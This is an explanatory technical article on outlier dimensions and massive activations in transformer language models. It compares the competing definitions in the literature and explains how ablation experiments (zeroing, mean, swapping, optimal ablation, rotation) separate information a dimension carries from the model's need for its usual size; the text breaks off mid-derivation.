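# What outlier dimensions in transformer hidden states encode, and how far models depend on them

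## Hidden states, coordinates and normalization in a transformer

Outlier dimensions are positions in a transformer language model's internal vectors where the values are far larger than elsewhere. A model can depend on very few of these values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four out of millions of internal values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and the model lost its ability to predict text.

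The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It turns text into vectors, changes them in a long series of steps, and converts the final vectors into predictions about words.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector of *d* numbers for each token in an embedding table. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied outliers in Google's BERT-base, which has *d* = 768. The largest models have a *d* in the tens of thousands. BERT and GPT-2 add a second vector to the embedding to mark the token's position in the text, while LLaMA encodes position later, inside attention.

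The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers call it the feed-forward block). A block does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it. The running vector that collects these additions is the residual stream. For the design that most current models share, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as a plain sum:

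$$h_i = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{j-1}))$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $F_j$ is the computation of block *j*, and Norm is a rescaling step defined below. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, so its last vector is the embedding plus 64 updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one block adds stays there for all later blocks unless one of them adds the opposite.

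A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at a given layer, for one token or for the whole sequence. A dimension is one coordinate of the hidden state. Because addition works coordinate by coordinate, coordinate 308 of an update changes only coordinate 308 of the stream, so one can follow "dimension 308" from layer to layer. Papers also call a dimension a "channel" or a "feature", and they call a single value at one dimension and one token an "activation". In BERT-base, a passage of 256 tokens has 256 × 768, or nearly 200,000, activations in the hidden state of every layer.

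### Attention, the MLP and the unembedding

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel on short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. For each token a head multiplies the block's input vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair, and the higher the score, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's update. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the whole operation in one line:

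$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The result for each token is a weighted average of values. An output matrix maps the results of all heads back to *d* numbers, which are added to the residual stream. Since the weights always sum to one, a head distributes the same total attention whether or not any token holds relevant information.

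The MLP block works on each token separately. In LLaMA and models built like it, the block has three matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to *z* for large positive ones. The gate and up matrices expand the vector, typically to three or four times *d* numbers, and the down-projection $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ brings it back to *d*. BERT and GPT-2 have a simpler version, with a single expanding matrix, a nonlinear function and the down-projection. In both versions, each dimension of the residual stream has its own row in the down-projection, and the weights in that row determine how much the block adds to that dimension.

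After the last block, the unembedding matrix *U* turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If *y* is the normalized final vector of a decoder such as LLaMA, the logit of vocabulary token *v* is

$$z_v = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\,U_{jv}$$

so each dimension contributes its value times a weight specific to that vocabulary token. A softmax over the logits gives the predicted probabilities.

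### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Sums of many updates can differ greatly in size from one token to the next and from one layer to the next. Normalization brings them to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that BERT and GPT-2 use. For a vector *x* of *d* numbers, LayerNorm computes the mean and the variance across the coordinates,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_k-\mu)^2,$$

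and then, for each dimension *j*,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_j$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain *g* and the bias *b* are learned vectors with one entry per dimension. All tokens share them, but each normalization step has its own. Some papers call the gain a scale or scaling factor and write it as γ, with β for the bias.

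Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a shorter operation. They suspected that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and that subtracting the mean adds little. RMSNorm keeps only the rescaling:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k^2}$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm on translation and other tasks and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. RMSNorm usually has no bias term, and practical versions add a small ε in the denominator.

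LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different results for *x* = (1, −1, 3, 1), with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0. The mean is 1 and the variance is 2, so LayerNorm returns about (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0). The root mean square is about 1.73, so RMSNorm returns about (0.58, −0.58, 1.73, 0.58). If the mean of *x* were zero, the two results would be the same.

Neither operation depends on the overall scale of *x*, so multiplying every coordinate by ten leaves the output unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Enlarging only one coordinate does change the output, because it increases the shared denominator and so shrinks the other coordinates.

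### Post-LN and pre-LN

The original transformer and BERT normalize after each addition, an arrangement called post-LN:

$$h_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_{i-1} + F_i(h_{i-1})\big)$$

GPT-2 and most later models normalize the input of each block instead, which is pre-LN:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + F_i\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{i-1})\big)$$

A pre-LN model also has one last normalization between the final block and the unembedding matrix.

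Developers moved from post-LN to pre-LN to make training more stable. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analysed both designs at the start of training. In post-LN, the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, are large near the output. A large learning rate therefore makes training unstable, and developers have to begin with very small steps and increase them gradually. In pre-LN the gradients stay moderate, and the researchers could leave out this warm-up stage. The developers of LLaMA also gave stability as their reason for using pre-LN, which they combined with RMSNorm.

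This difference affects how to interpret an outlier's size. In a post-LN model, the hidden state leaving a block has just passed through LayerNorm, so its scale depends on the learned gain and bias. It is also not exactly the plain sum given earlier, because each step rescales everything that came before. A pre-LN model normalizes only the input to each block. The stream keeps its raw values, so a coordinate can reach a magnitude in the thousands and stay there for dozens of blocks. A value of 50 would therefore mean something different in BERT than in LLaMA.

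| Model | Developer | Type | Normalization | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | encoder | LayerNorm | post-LN |
| RoBERTa | Meta | encoder | LayerNorm | post-LN |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | decoder | LayerNorm | pre-LN |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | decoder | LayerNorm | pre-LN |
| LLaMA | Meta | decoder | RMSNorm | pre-LN |

### Encoders, decoders and how to measure damage

The encoders and decoders in the table differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In an encoder, every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. Google trained BERT, an encoder, by picking 15% of the tokens at random, replacing most of them with a special mask token, and having the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. RoBERTa is a later model of the same kind. Researchers usually fine-tune such an encoder before they use it, training it further on a labelled task such as judging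 whether a film review is favourable.

A decoder predicts the next token from the ones before it. A causal mask keeps each position from attending to later tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Every position can therefore attend to the first token of a text, but only the last position can attend to the last token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia family of decoders in many sizes, along with intermediate versions saved during training, so researchers can trace when an outlier first appears.

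Both kinds of model train on the same measure of error, cross-entropy loss. If the model gives probability $p_n$ to the correct token at the *n*-th of *N* predictions, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n$$

A decoder makes a prediction at every position, while BERT's loss counts only the selected tokens. The loss for a prediction is 0 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand. A few confident mistakes can therefore raise the average loss considerably.

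Perplexity, $e^L$, expresses the same loss on another scale. A model with a perplexity of N is as uncertain as if it were choosing among N equally likely tokens, so perfect prediction gives 1 and uniform guessing gives the size of the vocabulary. In 2024 experiments by Sun and colleagues, the intact LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.70. Kovaleva and colleagues measured a loss of 2.30 for the intact BERT-base, also on WikiText, or a perplexity of about 10. The two figures can't be used to rank the models, because BERT fills a gap using context on both sides while LLaMA2 predicts the next token, and the models also split text into different tokens. Comparing a model with the same model after an intervention, on the same text, avoids both problems.

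### Why single dimensions were not expected to stand out

Almost nothing in this architecture gives one residual coordinate a different role from another. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices that can mix all the dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Yet in trained models a strong signal often sits in one or two coordinates, when this symmetry suggests it should spread over many. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually to a small degree, through its gains and biases and the subtraction of the mean. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model without these features, but its values were still concentrated in a few coordinates. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm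 that adjusts the weights during training. Which coordinates grow large appears to depend partly on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, and at the token with the largest values, no two runs shared any of their top three dimensions.

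## What counts as an outlier dimension

The hidden states at a given layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. An outlier dimension is a column with unusually large values, and a massive activation is a single unusually large cell. Researchers have used at least seven rules for what counts as "unusually large", and these rules often select different columns, so two papers on "outliers" in the same model may be about different dimensions.

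### Unusual LayerNorm weights

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for outliers in the model's weights. Dimension *j* stands out in a layer if both its gain and its bias in the layer's final LayerNorm lie at least three standard deviations from that layer's mean:

$$|g_j-\bar g|\ge 3\,\sigma_g \quad\text{and}\quad |b_j-\bar b|\ge 3\,\sigma_b$$

A dimension counts as an outlier of the model if it stands out by both gain and bias in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, five dimensions stand out by gain and two by bias, but only dimensions 308 and 381 stand out by both.

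The rule covers dimensions with unusually small gains as well as unusually large ones, so an outlier dimension can be nearly constant or vary strongly. In layer 11 of BERT-base, dimension 381 has a gain of 0.185, against an average of 0.817, and a bias of 1.234, against an average close to zero. If the normalized value moves between −1 and 1, the output moves only between about 1.05 and 1.42, so the dimension holds nearly the same value on every token. Dimension 308 in the same layer has a gain of 1.671 and a bias of −0.667, so its output moves between about −2.34 and 1.00 over the same range. Outlier dimensions identified from their weights also have unusual activations, with abnormally high magnitudes on up to 95% of WikiText tokens.

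Kovaleva and colleagues did not use the same thresholds for every model. They lowered the layer requirement to one third for BERT-large, and they lowered the distance to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, whose gains have a somewhat different distribution. They did not apply the rule to GPT-2, BART, ELECTRA or XLNet. For these models, they disabled dimensions one at a time and singled out those that raised the loss most.

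*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) counts a dimension as an outlier only if removing it hurts the model. This makes it true by definition that models depend on their outliers. To test that dependence empirically, researchers must first choose the dimensions by some other property and then remove them.

### Share of cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, started from a practical problem. Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

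$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A dimension's share of the average cosine similarity is its term in the cosine, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens and divided by the average cosine. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.13%. In layer 11, one dimension contributed 88% in BERT and one contributed 99.6% in XLNet. In the last layer, two dimensions contributed 92.5% in RoBERTa and three contributed 97% in GPT-2.

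Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions" and set no numerical cut-off. In the later layers, the gap between the top few dimensions and the rest is wide enough that none is needed. But in layer 2 of XLNet, the largest share is only 4.2%, and it is unclear where a cut-off would go.

The measure is highest for dimensions whose values lie far from zero on the same side for most tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, the top dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. If a dimension has large positive values for some tokens and large negative values for others, its contributions cancel out in the average, but it can still strongly affect which pairs of tokens look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel pointed this out and measured the variation in similarity separately.

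### Magnitude across layers and tokens

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, needed a rule for compressing models by storing numbers in 8 bits. The simplest 8-bit scheme rounds every value to one of 255 evenly spaced levels, with the spacing set by the largest value. If the largest value is 60, the levels are about 0.47 apart, and ordinary values between −3.5 and 3.5 are rounded to only about 15 of them. They therefore kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and compressed the rest.

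LLM.int8() defines an outlier dimension as one whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. The researchers chose 6 by trial, because treating every dimension that reached it as an outlier stopped the loss of quality from compression. They set the other two thresholds to find a single outlier in their smallest model, where the second most common candidate appeared in only one layer. All three thresholds therefore suit that study's models and purpose, and don't follow from any theory of transformers.

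Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to matrix multiplications in the attention and MLP blocks. In a pre-LN model most of these inputs are already normalized, so a magnitude of 6 there is not the same as a magnitude of 6 in the raw residual stream.

### Variance and median

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average variance of all dimensions. They credit this definition to Kovaleva and colleagues and to Puccetti and colleagues, although Kovaleva and colleagues' rule applies to LayerNorm weights. Rudman and colleagues computed the variance over sentence embeddings, with one vector per sentence, rather than over individual tokens. A dimension with a huge but constant value can't qualify because it has no variance.

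Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, define outliers by rank. They pool the absolute values of all dimensions over all inputs at one layer and mark the top 1% as extreme. A dimension is an outlier if its median value is extreme, which means that it has an extreme value on at least half of the inputs. Since only 1% of all values are extreme, at most 2% of dimensions can qualify, or 102 in a model with 5,120 dimensions.

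They took 50,000 contexts of 100 words from WikiText and recorded one vector per context in each of eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They concentrated on the last layer, and most of the outliers they found there were not outliers in earlier layers. In every model, the outliers were on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean magnitude.

### Massive activations

A massive activation occurs in one dimension at one token. Sun and colleagues' definition, which they call loose, requires a magnitude above 100 that is also at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median was 0.2. The fifth exceeds 100 and is nearly 800 times the median, yet they report at most four massive activations in this model. LLaMA2-13B has no such borderline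 case, because its two largest magnitudes are 1,264 and 781 and the third is 51.

### A toy case

A small invented example makes the differences concrete. Take a hidden state with 1,000 dimensions and 100 tokens, and suppose that it looks the same in every layer. In 997 of the columns the values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The other three columns are special:

- Column A is 8 on every token.
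- Column B is 2,500 on the first token and 0 on all others.
- Column C alternates between +4 and −4.

Only A is an outlier under Dettmers and colleagues' rule. B exceeds 6 on 1% of tokens, which is too few, and C never reaches 6. The single large value in B is a massive activation under Sun and colleagues' definition, and A and C contain none.

The variance rule gives a less obvious result. A has a variance of zero and C has a variance of 16. The mean of B is 25, so its variance is

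$$\frac{2500^2}{100}-25^2 = 61{,}875$$

and the average over all 1,000 columns is

$$\frac{997\cdot 1+0+61{,}875+16}{1000}\approx 62.9$$

The cut-off is five times this average, or about 314, so only B passes. Without B, the average would be about 1.01 and the cut-off about 5.1, so C would count as an outlier. One large value on one token in B therefore excludes C.

Ranking the values avoids this problem. The top 1% of the table's 100,000 values is 1,000 values, which puts the cut-off at a magnitude of about 2.65. A and C exceed it on every token, so both are outliers by Macocco and colleagues' rule. B has a median of 0, so it does not qualify, and raising its one large value to a million would not change the cut-off. C qualifies only because the ranking uses absolute values, as the median of its signed values is 0.

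Column A dominates cosine similarity. An ordinary token's vector has a squared length of about 997 + 64 + 16 = 1,077, so A adds 64/1,077, or about 0.06, to the cosine of almost every pair, while the other columns' contributions average out to nearly zero. B matters only when both tokens are first tokens. C adds about 0.015 to the cosine of half the pairs and subtracts the same from the other half, so its average contribution is close to zero, but it causes about a fifth of the variation in dot products among ordinary tokens.

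The example cannot settle the gain-and-bias rule, because it specifies activations and no weights.

Columns like C occur in real models but are uncommon. Of the 37 outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues counted in ten models, 31 keep the same sign. But in the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, both outliers take positive and negative values, and the more common one has quartiles of −9, −6 and 9.

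### How many outliers each model has

The counts below are for models before fine-tuning. ALBERT and DistilBERT are compact variants of BERT. GPT-J is a decoder from EleutherAI, and Mixtral is a decoder from Mistral AI.

| Rule | Outliers found |
|---|---|
| Gain and bias (Kovaleva and colleagues) | BERT-small 2, BERT-medium 2, BERT-base 2, BERT-large 3, multilingual BERT 3, RoBERTa 2 |
| Magnitude 6 (Dettmers and colleagues) | GPT-2: 117M 1, 345M 2, 762M 2, 1.5B 2; Meta decoders: 125M 2, 1.3B 4, 2.7B 5, 6.7B 6, 13B 7; GPT-J 6B 6 |
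| Magnitude 6, as applied by Sun and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B 10, LLaMA2-13B 25 |
| Variance (Rudman and colleagues) | BERT 2, ALBERT 3, DistilBERT 3, RoBERTa 4, GPT-2 6, Pythia-70M 2, Pythia-160M 35, Pythia-410M 11 |
| Median in top 1%, last layer (Macocco and colleagues) | Pythia-12b 36, Mistral-7b 28, Llama-3-8b 12, OLMo-2-13b 24, Qwen-14b 38, OPT-13b 4, Gemma-9b 6, StableLM-12b 23 |
| Massive activations (Sun and colleagues) | LLaMA2-7B up to 4 values in 2 dimensions, LLaMA2-13B 2 values in 2 dimensions, Mixtral-8x7B several values in 2 dimensions |

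The smallest GPT-2 has one outlier dimension by magnitude and six by variance, while three of its dimensions dominate cosine similarity in the last layer. These counts differ partly because one study measured inputs to matrix multiplications, another measured sentence embeddings and the third measured token vectors.

In the study by Dettmers and colleagues, the number of outlier dimensions rises or stays the same as perplexity improves, from one at a perplexity of 33.5 to seven at 12.5. Their spread across layers and tokens increases more abruptly with model size. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J they affect 62% of layers and 28% of tokens, and in the 6.7-billion-parameter Meta model they affect every layer and 75% of tokens. These two models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

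Fine-tuning can raise the number of outlier dimensions. Rudman and colleagues found that the count rose from 2 to 62 in BERT and from 11 to 129 in Pythia-410M, but fell from 35 to 27 in Pythia-160M. The counts after fine-tuning combine all outliers from five tasks and four random seeds, so they overstate how many a single fine-tuned model has.

### Outlier features and massive activations in LLaMA2

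The toy case was constructed so that A and B are different columns. Sun and colleagues tested whether the same separation holds in LLaMA2. They applied the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues and also required a dimension to meet them on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these were the dimensions with massive activations, which are dimensions 1415 and 2533 in the 7B model and 2100 and 4743 in the 13B model.

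Some of this separation follows from the definitions. Sun and colleagues' test sequences had 4,096 tokens, so a dimension must reach a magnitude of 6 on about 246 tokens to pass the 6% threshold. Massive activations occur on only one or two tokens per sequence in these models, so they cannot meet that condition alone. The test also shows that the dimensions containing them are not large on enough ordinary tokens to pass. Sun and colleagues appear to have applied the threshold of 6 to the raw residual stream, which may be one reason they found more outliers than the earlier study's maximum of seven.

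The result covers two models from one family. Macocco and colleagues offer related evidence from eight others. They searched the last layer, where their own outlier dimensions are most common, for massive activations and found none, using a criterion from a 2025 paper on "systematic outliers". This shows that the two phenomena differ in that layer, but a dimension with a massive activation in the middle of a network could still become an outlier dimension at the end.

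### Why an index belongs to one set of weights

A statement such as "dimension 308 is an outlier in BERT-base" holds only for a particular released version. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the outliers in Google's and Hugging Face's releases of BERT-base have different indices and signs. They also trained a BERT-medium from scratch, which had one outlier, at dimension 417, while the published BERT-medium has two. The random seed may not be the only cause of this difference, because they trained only on the BookCorpus collection of books. The Pythia-410m runs by McClendon and colleagues, which used different seeds, test the effect of the seed more cleanly, and their top dimensions also differed.

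The set of outliers also changes during training. After 4,000 training steps, Pythia-12b had 38 outlier dimensions by Macocco and colleagues' rule, but only 11 of them were among the final 36. At step 64,000 it had 21, and 18 of those were in the final set. Fine-tuning changes the set much less. After Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, its three strongest outliers were the same as before.

### The definitions side by side

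| Source | What it measures | Condition | Toy columns that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | LayerNorm gain and bias | both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers | undetermined |
| Puccetti and colleagues | effect of removal, as an added condition | removing the dimension damages the model | undetermined |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | share of the average cosine similarity between random tokens | no fixed cut-off | A |
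| Dettmers and colleagues | magnitude at the inputs to matrix multiplications | at least 6, in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens | A |
| Rudman and colleagues | variance across sentence embeddings | at least 5 times the average variance | B (C if B is absent) |
| Macocco and colleagues | median absolute value across inputs | within the top 1% of all absolute values in the layer | A and C |
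| Sun and colleagues | a single value at one dimension and one token | above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude | one value in B |

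## Carrying information, being used and being needed

When zeroing four values ruins LLaMA2-7B, it is tempting to conclude that those values hold something vital about the text. That conclusion mixes three separate claims about a dimension:

- The dimension carries information, meaning that its value helps to predict some property of the input, such as how common a token is.
- Later layers use that information, so the output depends on how the value varies.
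- The model needs the dimension, meaning that it performs much worse without it.

### Testing for information

Mutual information measures how much a dimension's value $x_j$ reveals about a property *Z*:

$$I(Z;x_j) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid x_j)$$

*H*(*Z*), the entropy of *Z*, is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the value, and *H*(*Z* | *x_j*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers usually estimate the mutual information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict *Z* from the hidden state and then tested on new inputs. Jacqueline Harding explains why this works in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a loss lower than *H*(*Z*) guarantees some mutual information. If half of all tokens have a property, the initial uncertainty is 0.69 nats, and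 a probe with a loss of 0.20 nats shows that the value removes at least 0.49 nats.

A coordinate that has the same value on every input has zero mutual information with the text, because seeing it removes no uncertainty about the text. This is true whether the value is 0 or 1,000.

A probe can also succeed because the value tracks a different property that correlates with the one being probed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that succeeds only because word frequency correlates with part of speech. This is a risk with outlier dimensions because token frequency is one of the main candidates for what they carry.

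### Testing for use

A network can encode information that does not affect its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a tiny network that takes three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its three hidden units compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, but erasing that unit does not change the output. Trained networks can behave similarly. In the controlled tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties with high accuracy even when the task did not require them.

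To test for use, researchers therefore have to change the value and see whether the output changes. In Harding's version of the test, they reduce the information about *Z*, leave the vector otherwise unchanged, and check whether performance drops. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways an intervention can fail. The model may still be able to recover the property afterward, or the intervention may damage other properties that correlate with it. Both can happen with a single dimension, because other dimensions may hold the same information and the dimension itself may hold more than one kind.

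Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong. If a dimension represents token frequency, then giving a rare token the value typical of a common one should make the model treat it as common. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that this should be a criterion. The experiment is still a demanding test, because few of the many kinds of damage that raise the loss would also shift the output in the predicted direction.

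A model can use a dimension without needing it. If two dimensions carry the same information and a later block uses both, removing either one may do little harm. A dimension can also have large values without being needed. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed.

### Feature, machinery and artifact

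If an outlier dimension is a feature, its variation carries information to later layers about some property of the input or the coming prediction. For this reading to hold, a probe must predict the property from the dimension's value on new text, and changing that value must change the output in a way consistent with the property.

If an outlier dimension is part of the model's machinery, the computation depends on its value staying near its usual size, whatever the text says. Fixing the value at that size should then leave the model almost intact, while removing it should do damage.

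An outlier dimension is an artifact if it is a by-product of training that the task does not require. Researchers can test this by training a comparable model in a way that prevents the outlier from forming. If that model performs equally well, the task did not require the outlier.

These readings can overlap. A dimension could hold a large constant that the computation needs and a small variation that carries information. It could also be both machinery and an artifact. Once a model's other weights have adapted to a constant value, removing that value can break that model, even if another training run would have produced an equally good model without it.

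### The argument from collapse

The inference from a ruined model to vital information has this form:

1. Zeroing the dimension ruins the model.
2. Zeroing removes only the information that the dimension carries.
3. Therefore the dimension carries vital information.

Experiments can establish the first premise. The second is an assumption, and it fails for a constant.

In a hypothetical pre-LN model with RMSNorm, 4,000 dimensions and every gain set to 1, suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 on every token and the others have a typical size of 1. The root mean square of the hidden state is about 15.8, so after normalization the next block receives about 63 in the large coordinate and about 0.06 in the others. An MLP neuron with a weight of 0.1 on the large coordinate therefore gets an extra 6.3 on every token, which acts as a bias term. During training, the weights adapt to this constant input.

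Setting the coordinate to zero removes the neuron's 6.3 and lowers the root mean square to about 1, so the other inputs to the block grow almost sixteenfold. The block never received such inputs in training, and its output may be useless, even though the removed value was the same for every text and carried no information about any of them.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage caused by replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or push it into a state that no training input produced. The paper's example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier only loses that information, it should give each answer a probability of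 one half, for a loss of 0.69. If it receives the component's value from the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. A constant coordinate carries no information about the input, so all the damage from zeroing it is spoofing.

A collapse is still evidence that the trained model needs the dimension, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the information in the dimension, its usual size, or both.

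### Four ways to remove a dimension

Ablation means replacing part of a network's internal state and measuring the effect. The choice of replacement determines what the result can show.

| Intervention | What it changes | If the damage is small | If the damage is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | removes both the variation and the usual size | the model does not need the dimension | the model needs its information, its size or both |
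| Mean-ablation | removes the variation and keeps the average size | the model does not need the variation | the model needs the variation, if the mean is an ordinary value |
| Swapping in values from other inputs | supplies a real value that belongs to the wrong input | the output depends little on the variation | later layers read the variation, but false information may cause part of the damage |
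| Retraining after removal | lets the other weights adapt | the task can do without the dimension | the dimension is hard to replace, or the retraining was too short |

Comparing zero-ablation with mean-ablation is the most direct test of the machinery reading. Sun and colleagues ran this comparison on the massive activations in LLaMA2 and found that setting them to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their mean values did almost no harm.

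Mean-ablation has problems too, as the toy columns from the previous section show. The positive and negative values in column C cancel out, so mean-ablation is the same as zero-ablation. Column B is large only on the first token, so its mean over all tokens is wrong at every position. For column B, one has to average each token position separately, as Li and Janson do for the network components they study.

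Their zero-ablation also skips the first position. In their setup that position holds the same padding token in every input, so they treat it as part of the architecture. This is reasonable for tracing information about the text, but it means the ablation can't show whether a model needs a massive activation there.

Swapping avoids artificial averages because the new value comes from a real input, but that value can still conflict with the rest of the hidden state. Swapping also can't detect whether the model depends on a constant value, since replacing 1,000 with 1,000 changes nothing. Where other dimensions hold the same information, swapping may reveal a use that mean-ablation misses, because later layers then receive conflicting signals instead of a neutral one.

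Li and Janson propose a stricter alternative, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best one. They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2-small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage of zero-ablation, 33.0% of that of mean-ablation and 17.7% of that of swapping, so most of the damage from zero-ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement. These percentages may not carry over to outlier dimensions, since they describe whole components in one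 small model, but the same reasoning applies. If a coordinate never varies, replacing it with the best constant does no damage, even if zero-ablation breaks the model.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's hidden states and measures the effect on its predictions. As a control, it removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. This control is too weak for outliers, because zeroing a value of 1,000 moves the hidden state by 1,000, while zeroing a value of 0.2 moves it by only 0.2. A fairer control would move the hidden state equally far in another direction.

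Retraining differs from the other three interventions because it produces new weights, and Li and Janson point out that conclusions about those weights need not apply to the original model. Even if performance recovers, the original model may have relied heavily on the dimension. Retraining is useful for testing the artifact reading, which concerns what other weights could do.

### Rotating the residual stream

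A further question is whether the model needs the large value to sit in a single coordinate. Imagine rotating every hidden state of a pre-LN model with RMSNorm by the same matrix *R*. A rotation changes coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. Before rotating, fold the gains into the matrices that read from the stream, because the gains act on each coordinate separately and would interfere with the rotation. Then change every matrix that touches the stream:

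$$x \to Rx, \qquad W_{\mathrm{in}} \to W_{\mathrm{in}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\mathrm{out}} \to R\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

$W_{\mathrm{in}}$ stands for the matrices through which a block reads, with the gains already included, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ for the matrix through which it writes. The embeddings rotate like the hidden states, and the unembedding matrix undoes the rotation at the end. Since *R* preserves length, RMSNorm divides by the same number as before, and

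$$W_{\mathrm{in}}R^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rx) = W_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

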